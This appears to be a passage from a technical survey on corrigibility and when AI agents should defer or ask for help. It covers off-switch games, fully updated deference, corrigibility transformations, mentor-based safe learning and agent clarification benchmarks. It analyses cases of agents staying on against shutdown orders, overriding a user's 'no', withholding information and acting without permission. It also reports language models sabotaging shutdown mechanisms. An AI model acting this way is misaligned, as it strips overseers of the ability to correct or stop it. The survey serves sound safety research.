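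The worst-case guarantee holds only if the set is wide enough to cover the truth. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, the agent with 40% and 70% in its set will pay 25 cents for the ticket on tails and lose 15 cents on average. A wider set would prevent this, but it can stop the agent from learning. Vallinder examines this problem in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*. Suppose the set includes every forecaster who starts as if they had already seen some number of imaginary tosses. After 50 heads in 100 real tosses, a forecaster who began with a million imaginary heads still gives heads a probability above 99.9%, and one who began with a million imaginary tails gives it less than 0.1%. The agent's range of probabilities for the next toss still runs from almost 0 to almost 1, as it did before the first toss.

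## Why an uncertain agent may still refuse to defer

An agent whose model includes the truth can also resist a person who wants to stop it. In the off-switch game, the robot can act, switch itself off, or let the human decide. Outside the game, a robot could also stay on, study what the human wants, and then do it without consulting her.

### Studying people instead of obeying them

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised the problem of fully updated deference. An agent that defers because it has something to learn has no reason to defer once it has learned all it can.

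Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the argument with an AI that is unsure which office supplies people want. Suppose it considers red paperclips and yellow staples equally likely, and that the right product is worth 100 and the wrong one nothing. If it guesses, it expects 50. If people switch it off, they will make what they want less efficiently, for a result worth 60, so the AI prefers being switched off to guessing. But if it can stay on and find out what they want before making it, which lowers the value by 5, it expects 95 and prefers to stay on.

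Making the AI more uncertain doesn't help. With a hundred equally likely products, guessing is worth 1, but studying people first is still worth 95. The AI also has a reason to resist before it has learned anything, because it can foresee that it will learn. It doesn't ever have to become certain to resist, either. Yudkowsky points out that it will stop investigating when it no longer expects evidence to resolve its remaining doubt. From then on it maximises the average of the remaining reward functions, and so behaves as if it had a single fixed one.

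If people want one of the products on the AI's list, they are better off with 95 than with 60, and the AI is right to stay on. If they want no more office supplies at all, the AI still wrongly expects 95, and staying on is bad for them.

Stuart Russell, who leads the research centre that works on assistance games, made a similar point in an exchange with Yudkowsky published on Astral Codex Ten. He argued that the paperclip story only works because someone gave the AI a prior that rules out everything people might really want. He also argued that staying on to observe people is itself an action, which might use scarce resources or block a railway line. An AI that isn't sure people would allow this should therefore tell them its plan and let them decide.

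This reply requires the AI to have some doubt about whether staying on is good. In the example it has none, so it would treat a shutdown order as a mistake. Suppose instead that it thinks there is a 10% chance that people want something its methods will never identify, in which case its efforts would do damage worth 300. Staying on is then worth 0.9 × 95 − 0.1 × 300 = 55.5, which is less than 60, so the AI lets people switch it off. But if it expects to discover the missing goal by studying people for longer, staying on looks best again.

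Yudkowsky thinks that any rule for learning preferences that people can currently write down would end up so far from what they want that an AI acting on the learned preferences would destroy everything they value. Russell thinks small errors are tolerable, because if the AI's final view of human preferences gives people 99.9% of what they could have had, that is probably much better than they would manage alone. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nothing can correct. Carey's robot with the sign error has such a model.

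Yudkowsky accepts that a rule for learning preferences is probably much simpler than the preferences themselves, so looking for one is progress. But a perfect rule would produce a machine that never needs correcting, which isn't the same as one that accepts correction. If the programmers left out a line of the rule, the machine would not let them add it.

Someone can accept Yudkowsky's argument and still want uncertain agents. The argument is strongest for an AI that can learn nearly everything it needs without people's cooperation. An assistant that still depends heavily on people gains more from asking them, and its uncertainty could prevent many ordinary mistakes while researchers look for a better rule.

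### When the answer may be wrong

In the original off-switch game, the robot learns what the human thinks only by letting her decide. Neth separates learning from deferring by supposing that her answer can mislead the robot. A bad connection may garble it, or she may be lying, deceiving herself or answering strategically.

The hotel assistant's error limits are about 31% for values from −40 to 60 and 1.2% for values from −10 to 90. These limits are for an assistant that has to do whatever it hears, but they also determine whether an assistant that is free to choose should respect a "no".

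With the second range and a 2% chance of a wrong answer, the probability that the user would like the hotel but says "no" is 0.9 × 0.02 = 1.8%, and the probability that she would dislike it and says "no" is 0.1 × 0.98 = 9.8%. So after a "no", there is still a 1.8 / 11.6 = 15.5% chance that she would like it. A hotel she likes is worth 45 on average and one she dislikes is worth −5, so booking against her stated wishes has an expected utility of 0.155 × 45 − 0.845 × 5 = 2.8.

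| Chance of a wrong answer | Value of booking after a "no" (range −40 to 60) | Value of booking after a "no" (range −10 to 90) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −20 | −5 |
| 1% | −19.3 | −0.8 |
| 2% | −18.5 | 2.8 |
| 10% | −12.9 | 20 |
| 40% | 5 | 37.9 |

When the number is positive, the assistant makes the booking no matter what she says. It has no reason to avoid hearing her answer, because a free answer can't lower its expected utility, but the answer won't change what it does. Neth calls this "cold comfort".

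Neth doubts that a designer could program the assistant to treat every answer as reliable, because an agent with such a poor model of people would be bad at many useful tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy.

Neth accepts that an assistant with a reasonable prior can reasonably overrule answers that are probably wrong. But the off-switch game was supposed to make people safe even if nobody could write down the right goal for the machine, and writing down the right prior over goals is presumably just as hard. The stakes can also be much higher than a hotel bill. Neth borrows Russell's example of a plan that stops climate change but permanently turns the sky orange. An AI confident enough in the plan, and with some doubt about people's answers, would carry it out without asking.

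### Reasons to avoid information

An agent can also refuse to listen at all. By Good's theorem, free information never lowers an agent's expected utility, provided that the agent maximises expected utility and is sure it will update by Bayes's rule. Neth gives reasons why AI agents might fail either condition.

Designers may want an agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, as many people do. One rule that does this starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the user likes the hotel, which is worth 45 if she does and −5 if she doesn't. Booking at once then scores −5 + 0.9² × 50 = 35.5.

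Suppose the assistant can ask her first, and her answer has a 4% chance of being wrong. After a "no", the chance that she would like the hotel is 27%, so booking scores −5 + 0.27² × 50 = −1.3, and the assistant would not book. Listening therefore leads to 45 with probability 86.4%, 0 with probability 13.2% and −5 with probability 0.4%. That scores −5 + 0.996² × 5 + 0.864² × 45 = 33.6, which is less than the 35.5 for booking without asking. The assistant would therefore book without asking, because a mistaken "no" would make it give up a good booking. If her answers were always right, listening would score 36.5 and the assistant would ask.

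Agents that use sets of probabilities and dislike ambiguity can avoid information for similar reasons.

The second condition is hard to meet because exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable. An agent may also realise that its own updating could go wrong. Suppose the user's answers are always right, but the assistant gives a 2% probability to mishandling her answer and doing the opposite. With values from −10 to 90, asking is worth 40.5 − 41 × 0.02 = 39.7, and booking at once is worth 40. When the fault lay in her answer, the assistant could ask and then ignore what she said. When the fault lies in its own updating, it can't rely on itself to do that, so it does better not to ask. Neth claims more generally that for any chance of updating wrongly, however small, there is some situation in which it is best to refuse free information.

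### Many rounds and many questions

The off-switch game lasts one round, so a robot that switches off loses no later opportunities. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) extends it to 100 rounds with two possible actions. The robot proposes the first action, and the human tells it to switch off. The robot correctly concludes that the action is bad, but the other action might be good, and there are 99 rounds left in which to take it. So the robot does nothing that round, stays on, and proposes the second action in the next round.

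Freedman and Gleave solve this by giving the human a third reply, "wait", which rejects a proposal without ending the game. If she can say "wait" but orders a shutdown instead, the robot can infer that none of its actions is worth taking. This inference assumes she makes no mistakes, but people do make mistakes, and they make more when judging long plans. The robot could ask about one small step at a time, but it would have to ask far more often. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that checks with its owner before picking up a mug, rinsing a plate or touching a cushion.

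As with the hotel, even a small penalty for asking can outweigh the benefit. The penalties add up over many rounds, so the best robot sometimes acts without permission.

Freedman and Gleave find these robots' failures somewhat reassuring, because the robots mostly pause or behave cautiously and are unlikely to carry out the plan that the human rejected. A commenter on their post doubted that small steps are always easy to judge. If a capable AI asked for approval to send individual bits over an internet connection, the person approving them would have no idea what the bits would do.

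### When each side knows something the other doesn't

So far, the human has known everything relevant about the action. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, each side sees only part of the situation. One example concerns an AI that helps someone delete files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The AI has a piece of code that is equally likely to be legacy code, which works on version 1.0, or modern code, which works on 2.0. Only the AI knows which it is. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

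| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the AI always waits for her decision. On version 1.0, the code is worth (3 − 5) / 2 = −1 on average, so she stops it. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5) / 2 = 2, so she lets it run. The average result is 1.

The best joint policy is for the AI to run legacy code at once and wait only when the code is modern. Running legacy code gains (3 − 1) / 2 = 1 on average. When the AI waits, the human approves on version 2.0 for a gain of 5 and refuses on version 1.0 for a gain of 0, so waiting gains 2.5 on average. The overall average is 7/4. The AI bypasses her half the time, although she is perfectly rational and they both want the same thing.

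If the AI could tell her which code it had, waiting every time would be worth (3 + 5) / 4 = 2, and it could always defer. But if she could tell it her version instead, it could get the same 2 without ever deferring. In general, a side that knows everything the other knows can safely make all the decisions.

It would be natural to expect more deference when the human learns more, but the opposite can happen. In a second version of the game there are three equally likely operating systems and two types of code:

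| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If she can see only the first digit of her version, the AI does best by always waiting. She approves on version 2.0 and refuses otherwise, for an average payoff of 1. If she can see the full version number, always waiting averages 7/6, but running type A at once and waiting only with type B averages 4/3. Under this second policy, she can infer from the AI's waiting that the code is type B. Since she also knows her exact version, she can block the one combination with a payoff of -5 and allow the other two. If the AI waited with both types, she would learn nothing from its waiting.

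Giving the AI less information can also reduce deference. Suppose an AI handles routine, doubtful and dangerous jobs in equal numbers, and only the owner knows whether she has a backup, which she does half the time. A routine job is worth 5 with or without a backup. The other jobs are worth 1 with a backup, but without one a doubtful job is worth −1 and a dangerous one −9. An AI that can distinguish all three does routine jobs without asking and asks about the rest, which she approves if she has a backup. If the AI can't distinguish doubtful jobs from routine ones, its best policy is to do both without asking and ask only about dangerous ones. Asking about everything would be worse, because without a backup she would have to refuse the routine jobs too.

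Better communication doesn't reliably make the AI more willing to defer unless it is complete. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* proves that giving the AI one more message it can send may change it from always waiting to hardly ever waiting. Extra information never lowers the average payoff if both sides play optimally. But if the human doesn't consider what the AI's waiting implies, knowing more can lead her to decisions that lower the payoff, which could give the AI a reason to keep her uninformed.

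An AI that bypasses her to maximise the payoffs in a model also takes away her chance to object. This matters even though the best joint policy by definition gives her the highest payoff, because those payoffs may not capture everything she cares about.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a failure that hurts both a warehouse robot and its operator. The robot can go ahead with a fast grasp from a high shelf or ask the operator first. Its sensors show that a bracket is about to give way, which the operator can't see from the floor. The grasp is worth 430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, and she puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. Her expected payoff from the grasp is therefore 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she would let the robot continue even if it asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100, so the robot goes ahead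 without asking, and the shelf collapses.

This robot knows that the grasp is dangerous, but it isn't sure how much the operator minds accidents. It doesn't defer because she wouldn't treat its question as a warning. If they both understood that it asks only when it has found a hazard, she would stop it at once. The robot thinks there is a 50% chance that she would want to stop a hazardous grasp, so this shared understanding is worth 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 on average. Without it, she would step in only if she already put the chance of a hazard above 34%. She could also learn from experience, but only after an accident, because 90% of hazardous grasps end in a toppled stack or a dropped item and safe ones never do. An interface that asks about everything would make each question uninformative again.

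### Building deference in separately

Several researchers have tried to make agents accept correction whether or not they are uncertain about their goals. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts from any goal that doesn't value blocking corrections for its own sake, and changes how the agent earns its reward:

1. Give the agent a free way to reject an order to stop or to change its goal. It then has no reason to pay for other ways of blocking orders, such as unplugging its off switch.
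2. For each action, predict how much the original goal would gain in the long run if the agent rejected all such orders.
3. Pay the agent that prediction as soon as it chooses the action, whether or not it rejects orders, and make it care only about this immediate reward.
4. Add a small bonus for accepting orders.

Suppose fetching coffee is worth 10, unplugging the switch costs 1, and someone is about to tell the robot to stop. With a bonus of 0.1, the payoffs are:

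| Robot's choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch coffee, reject orders | 10 | 10 |
| Fetch coffee, accept orders | 0 | 10.1 |
| Unplug the switch, reject orders | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug the switch, accept orders | 9 | 9.1 |

The transformed robot leaves the switch alone and accepts the order. Hudson proves that, under certain conditions, it performs as well as the original until an order arrives. In one test, an agent crossed a grid where some tiles sent legitimate shutdown signals and others sent illegitimate ones, and the agent could disable either kind. The transformed agent usually disabled only the illegitimate ones. An agent that Hudson had hard-coded to accept legitimate signals almost never behaved as intended. This can happen because an agent that accepts a signal can still disable its source beforehand. The 2026 version of *Corrigibility Transformation* also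 reports success with language models that received the transformed goal in their prompts.

The method avoids the problem of fully updated deference because it works for a bad goal as well as a good one. But it gives the agent no reason to ask what people want. Somebody has to notice a mistake in the goal and know what to change, and the agent may do permanent damage first. The transformed goal also discourages the agent from blocking an order only if blocking it requires the agent to give something up.

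Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives an agent five separate terms to maximise. In order of priority, they reward waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for failing to wait. The agent waits regardless of what it or the human knows, so the reversals in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* don't affect it. In the file-deletion game it would earn 1 instead of 7/4, unless it also told the user which code it had. It would also be as tiresome as the robot that asks about cushions, because it seeks approval at every step.

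Nayebi also proves that accepting correction and being beneficial are independent. An agent can always obey and still do harm on average if the human approves the wrong actions. The guarantee of benefit therefore relies on the human stopping the agent whenever its action looks worse than shutting down. Nayebi says the design is not a ready-made solution for current language models.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* combines both approaches. It gives shutdown orders absolute priority over the task, so no amount of success can justify ignoring them. But it also proves that a robot assisting an imperfect human will stay under her supervision only if it models its uncertainty about what she wants. It also allows her preferences to be incomplete, so she may find two options impossible to compare. People forced to choose between such options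 may choose differently each time, and a robot that takes those choices at face value will consider the people irrational and defer to them less.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved that an agent with a preference about whether someone presses its shutdown button will try to influence the outcome, and that a useful agent will often have such a preference. An agent with incomplete preferences could avoid this by having no preference between a short run and a long one, even if one is made slightly better. Thornley's related proposal is that an agent should choose as if it could not affect how long it runs.

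Hudson objects that unlikely events could then dominate the agent's choices. Suppose a delivery robot can take a route worth 10, or a route worth 100 only if guards don't stop it, which they do 999 times in 1,000. If the robot ignores how its choice affects its chance of being stopped, it compares 100 with 10 and takes the second route, even though that route is worth 0.1 on average.

Telling a model to allow shutdown does not ensure that it will. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* describes experiments in which language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, the part of the input that usually takes precedence.

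Anthropic relies on training and on reasons written in ordinary language. *Claude's Constitution* describes how Anthropic wants its language model Claude to behave. In the chapter *Being Broadly Safe*, Anthropic asks Claude to rank not undermining human oversight above being broadly ethical. Claude should not actively undermine people with the proper authority when they act as a check on AI, for example by telling Claude to stop, but this doesn't require blind obedience. Anthropic's stated reason is that a good person in Claude's position would respect this minimal oversight during the current period of AI development. Anthropic also admits that training is difficult and that Claude may not always live up to the document.

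Anthropic's reason could apply even to a model that had no doubt about what people want, because people would still be unable to tell whether its training had worked. This approach does not guarantee that the model will accept the reasons or act on them. A comment on the forum post *Claude's new constitution* mentions people who prefer to train models only to follow instructions. They worry that a model with long-term goals of its own could decide to subvert human oversight for the greater good.

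## Asking for help when mistakes cannot be undone

An agent that always accepts correction can still do permanent damage before anyone corrects it. Learning by trial and error adds to this danger, because the agent finds out which actions are bad by taking them.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example of an agent with two actions. One earns 1 every round, and the other leads to a trap, a state in which the agent earns 0 forever. If the agent doesn't know which is which, no learning method can guarantee a good result, because trying an action to find out may trap the agent.

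Most theories of learning assume that the agent can recover from any mistake, or that someone returns it to the start after each attempt. That is reasonable for a chess program but not for surgery. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) shows that, without such an assumption, an agent guaranteed to become optimal in the long run must keep trying everything. In a difficult enough environment, it therefore ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself.

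An agent that may meet traps therefore needs evidence about an action before taking it. One source is a person who already knows what is safe.

### When to ask

The basic rule is to ask when the probability of error times the loss from an error is greater than the loss from asking. If the loss is 100 from an error and 5 from asking, the agent should act alone only when it is more than 95% sure.

An overconfident agent will fail to ask for help when it should, like the garage robot that put a 10% risk at 1%. If it is 97% confident but right only 85% of the time, it acts alone and loses 15 on average, when it would lose 5 by asking.

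The larger the possible loss, the more confident the agent must be before acting, and the harder that confidence is to check. If an error loses 10,000, the agent needs to be more than 99.95% sure. To show with 95% confidence that its error rate is that low, it would have to make about 6,000 similar decisions without an error, and any error along the way might cause the loss it was trying to avoid. Language models' stated confidence is often unreliable even at much lower levels.

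The rule also ignores that the helper may be wrong and that the answer may be useful again. If the helper is wrong 2% of the time, asking has an expected loss of 5 + 2 = 7, so the agent should act alone when it is more than 93% sure. An agent that is rightly 97% sure shouldn't ask about a single decision, because acting alone has an expected loss of only 3. But if the same question will come up ten times and the agent wouldn't otherwise discover an error, acting alone has an expected loss of 30, so the agent should ask.

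### Avoiding catastrophe with a mentor

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor at any step to show what they would do in that situation. The payoff for each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, at that step, given that none has happened yet. The product of these payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 steps.

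The agent never observes these payoffs, because in practice people see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. The agent's shortfall is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own. As runs get longer, the shortfall and the fraction of steps on which the agent asks for help should both approach zero.

Ordinary learning theory only requires the average loss per step to approach zero. By that standard, 1,000 mistakes in a million steps is better than 100 in 10,000, even though it means ten times as many chances for disaster.

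To learn from the mentor without asking at every step, the agent has to apply old advice to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that this works when the situations are similar:

|payoff of the right advice − payoff of advice from another situation| ≤ L × distance between the situations

Here the right advice is what the mentor would do now, and L is a constant. Suppose L is 0.001 per kilogram and a doctor approved a dose for a 70-kilogram patient. Giving the same dose to a 72-kilogram patient then lowers the chance of a safe outcome by at most 0.002.

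Even with this assumption, the general result is negative. An agent that asks on a shrinking fraction of steps can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe when the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof builds a hard case:

1. Divide the range of situations into many equal sections, and toss a coin for each to decide which of two actions is right there.
2. Give the right action a payoff of 1. Let the payoff of the wrong action dip slightly below 1 in the middle of the section and return to 1 at the edges. Advice from one section then reveals nothing about the next.
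3. If there are far more sections than questions, the agent has no advice in most sections and must guess.
4. Each wrong guess adds very little risk, but the guesses add up.

Suppose the situations lie on a line of length 1, L is 1, and there are 10,000 sections. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps will be wrong on about 450,000 of those steps. Each wrong step lowers its chance of safety by 0.000025 on average, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^−11.25, or one in 77,000.

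*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites this work as proof that agents must ask at a linear rate, meaning on a fixed fraction of steps, or risk catastrophe. That holds in general, but the hard case needs a mentor whose choices follow no pattern from one section to the next. For mentors whose behaviour is simple enough to learn, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that succeeds:

1. Start with a set of policies (rules that give an action for every situation) and weight them equally.
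2. Ask the mentor on a few randomly chosen steps, and reduce the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
3. On the other steps, draw a policy at random according to the weights and see what it would do.
4. Find the nearest stored case in which the mentor chose that same action. If it is too far away, ask the mentor and store the answer. Otherwise, take the action.

The first three steps limit the number of mistakes, and the fourth limits the harm from each. If the agent makes 1,000 mistakes and each adds a risk of at most 0.001%, the total added risk is at most 1%.

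The guarantee holds only if the agent's set of policies includes the mentor's and is simple enough that standard methods could learn it if no mistake were catastrophic. For some sets, the situations must also be partly random rather than chosen entirely by an opponent. The guarantee is only relative to the mentor, so it means little unless the mentor is almost always safe. If no such mentor exists, Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid the application.

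### When actions change what comes next

A surgical robot should also do its job well, and its actions affect which situations it faces later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to an agent that earns rewards in an environment where some changes are permanent.

They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would earn in a separate run from the same start. A common alternative compares the two only in situations the agent reaches. An agent stuck in a trap gets a perfect score on that measure, because the mentor could do no better there.

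The proof divides the agent's shortfall in reward into the part that comes from reaching worse situations than the mentor would and the part that comes from choosing worse actions in them. Both parts are small if the agent avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor, in the sense of the earlier model. Over T steps, the shortfall in reward is at most T + 1 times the shortfall in safety. Since the safety shortfall approaches zero as runs get longer, the average reward per step approaches the mentor's.

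But the agent may need to ask an enormous number of questions. If n numbers describe a situation, the upper bound on the fraction of steps where the agent asks a question shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table leaves out constant factors, which can be large.

| Numbers describing a situation | Questions in a million steps | Questions in a billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |
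| 100 | 93% | 90% |

The agent must also measure distances perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody knows how to build one. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, though the agent could ask far fewer questions if it started with a record of the mentor's past decisions.

### Bayesian agents with a mentor

Kosoy's agent uses explicit probabilities to decide when to ask for help. It begins with a finite list of equally likely hypotheses, each describing the environment and how an advisor behaves in it. The advisor never enters a trap, so any action the advisor might take is safe. The agent chooses its plans by Thompson sampling. If any hypothesis still on the list implies that the advisor would never take the planned action, the agent lets the advisor act instead.

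In the example with two actions, each hypothesis implies that the advisor would avoid a different action. The agent therefore can't take either action safely, so it asks the advisor. The advisor's choice rules out one hypothesis, and the agent never has to ask again.

The agent also drops hypotheses that have become very improbable, because they could otherwise force it to keep asking. There is a small risk that it drops the true hypothesis. In return, if the agent plans 10,000 times further ahead, the limit on its number of questions grows only about tenfold. The agent can also outperform its advisor, who needs only some chance of taking the best action.

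*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows an infinite list of hypotheses, such as every environment that a computer program could simulate. The agent takes the most probable hypotheses until they cover a fraction β of its posterior, then chooses the plan whose worst case across those hypotheses is best. It tends to ask its mentor when the mentor might do much better than that worst case, and it always asks when the worst case is zero.

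They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event of a kind that has not happened before. For any such event, the list includes a hypothesis that matches the true environment until the event happens and predicts zero reward from then on. Observations made before the event cannot distinguish this hypothesis from the truth. If β is high enough, the hypothesis stays in the agent's set, so the worst case for causing the event is zero reward, and the agent does something else or asks for help.

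Suppose the prior gives the truth a probability of 1% and the disaster version 0.1%. To keep the risk of causing the event at or below 1%, β must be at least 99.999%. A major advantage is that the designers don't have to define what counts as a disaster. The drawback, as with the worst-case rule for lava, is that the agent also avoids harmless new events unless the mentor causes them first. The agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and almost stops asking for help. But there is no limit on how long that takes, and the calculations are intractable for rich sets of hypotheses.

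| | What the agent must start with | When it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | A finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth | A remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never do this |
| Cohen and Hutter | A prior that gives the true environment and the mentor's policy some probability | The mentor might do much better than the agent's worst case |
| Plaut and colleagues | A learnable set of policies that includes the mentor's, and a measure of distance | No similar case supports the action (plus occasional random checks) |

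Plaut and colleagues' agent has no prior over environments. Its weights on policies resemble a posterior, but it decides when to ask mainly by how far a case is from familiar ones. That distance is large where the agent has had little advice and shrinks as it gets more. On the weak reading of the claim, this counts as representing ignorance, much as a gambler's memory of wins and losses can.

The measure of distance still contains assumptions about the world. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray that measure 3 and 3.1 millimetres. If the risk of cancer jumps above 3 millimetres, a measure that counts these spots as similar will lead the agent to reuse the wrong advice without asking. A Bayesian with no hypothesis about the jump could make the same mistake.

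### Robots that ask

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, set the threshold for asking from labelled examples. In their system, KnowNo, a language model suggests four possible next steps for a robot, and the system adds a fifth option, "not listed". The model then assigns a confidence to each. Because these numbers may be wrong, KnowNo adjusts its threshold with a statistical method called conformal prediction:

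1. Collect 400 example scenarios and label the correct step in each.
2. Record how much confidence the model gave to each correct step.
3. Choose a cutoff that the correct step reaches in, say, about 85% of the examples.
4. In a new scenario, keep every option that reaches the cutoff. If exactly one remains, do it. Otherwise, ask a person.

Suppose the cutoff is 20% and someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave. If the model gives the plastic bowl a probability of 55% and the metal bowl 30%, the robot asks which one. If the probabilities are 90% and 5%, the robot puts the plastic bowl in without asking.

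The guarantee holds even when the model's confidence is inaccurate. If a model often assigns low confidence to the correct step, the cutoff is lower and the robot asks for help more often. In a kitchen task with a target of 85%, KnowNo chose correct plans 87% of the time with either of two language models. It asked for help in 67% of cases with PaLM-2L and in 86% with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters. The physical robot, using PaLM-2L, completed 76% of tasks, compared with 51% without help. The guarantee covers the plan but not whether the robot can carry it out.

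*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the guarantee is an average over scenarios and requires new scenarios to resemble the examples. Because it is an average, a robot could meet an 85% target while mishandling every metal bowl, if metal bowls are rare. The method also counts a ruined microwave and the wrong brand of soda as one error each. With 400 examples, it cannot guarantee an error rate below about 0.25% unless it keeps every option and always asks for help. Guaranteeing a rate of 0.05% would take about 2,000 examples.

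Later systems try to ask less often or to calibrate on whether the whole task succeeds. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) notes that poor confidence scores make a robot keep too many options and ask too much. It reduces unnecessary questions by separating what the person wants from how likely each behaviour is to provide it. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) covers models that control a robot from images and instructions. It sets the threshold for asking by whether complete runs of a task succeed, because one doubtful action can affect everything that follows.

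### When language-model agents ask

Software agents based on language models already stop to ask questions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 500,000 sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and less often to clarify a vague request (13%) or get approval for an action (11%).

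The pattern suggests that Claude's questions track its uncertainty to some extent. Anthropic cautions that Claude may still ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments. Claude also classified the sessions, because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading them.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents ask for help at the right moments. They removed or made unclear several necessary details in each of 300 programming and database tasks, such as how long a "quick" pit stop lasts. Agents usually discovered the gaps only after starting work, and could then ask a simulated person, who answered only relevant questions. The table shows results for the database tasks, where a pass means success in at least one of three attempts.

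| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

No model passed more than 10% of the programming tasks when it had to ask for missing information. One missed gap was enough to fail a task, and the average task had almost four. The GPT models mostly went ahead on wrong assumptions, while Gemini asked more questions on the database tasks, but its questions were poorly targeted. Training can help. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for asking relevant questions that covered the gaps, it asked better questions and passed more tasks, including in the domain it had not trained on.

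Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, found that how often a model asks questions also depends on its harness, the software that gives it tools and manages its context. They ran five models in four harnesses, 20,160 runs in total, with some of the instructions vague or missing. The rate of questions varied more between harnesses than between models.

The type of missing information mattered too. When the goal was unclear, agents completed 57 percentage points fewer tasks than with full instructions. When the restrictions were unclear, completion fell by only 2 points, but compliance with the restrictions fell by 73. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the agents' questions would let them complete much of the unfinished work but prevent few of the violations. An unclear goal makes a task hard to finish, which gives the agent a reason to ask, but an agent unaware of a restriction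 can finish without noticing that anything is missing.

A harness can require human approval for irreversible actions, however confident the model is. Anthropic warns that making people approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. But in its sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, so a rule limited to those would interrupt people far less often.

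## How well language models know what they know

An approval rule can cover the few irreversible actions. For everything else, a language model needs some estimate of how likely it is to be right in order to decide sensibly whether to ask, abstain or go ahead.

### Four ways to read a model's confidence

Suppose a language model has picked up the common mistake that the capital of Australia is Sydney. (It is Canberra.) There are four main ways to find out how confident the model is in this answer:

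- Software can read the probability that the model gave to the tokens it wrote.
- A user can ask for a number, and the model might write "90%".
- Software can ask the question 20 times and count how often the answers agree.
- Researchers can mark thousands of the model's answers to other questions, then train a predictor to judge from the network's internal activity whether an answer will be right. The simplest kind, a probe, just takes a weighted sum of that activity.

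Token probabilities measure how likely the model is to write particular words, so a model that almost always gives the same answer can still split its probability between two wordings of it. A confidence score written by the model is itself generated text, and ordinary training does little to make it accurate. Agreement between repeated answers avoids the wording problem if the software groups answers with the same meaning, but it measures consistency, not truth. If the model nearly always writes "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, all three measures can be high even though the answer is wrong. A predictor trained on answers marked right or wrong could do better, but what it learned may not carry over to new questions.

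Measured calibration error depends greatly on the method used to get a model's confidence. Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, had models rate texts for 14 qualities, such as politeness, and counted a rating as right if it was close enough to a human one. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the calibration error was 0.19 for token probabilities, 0.42 for stated confidence, 0.43 for agreement, and 0.63 for the probability the model gave to "True" when asked whether its rating was correct.

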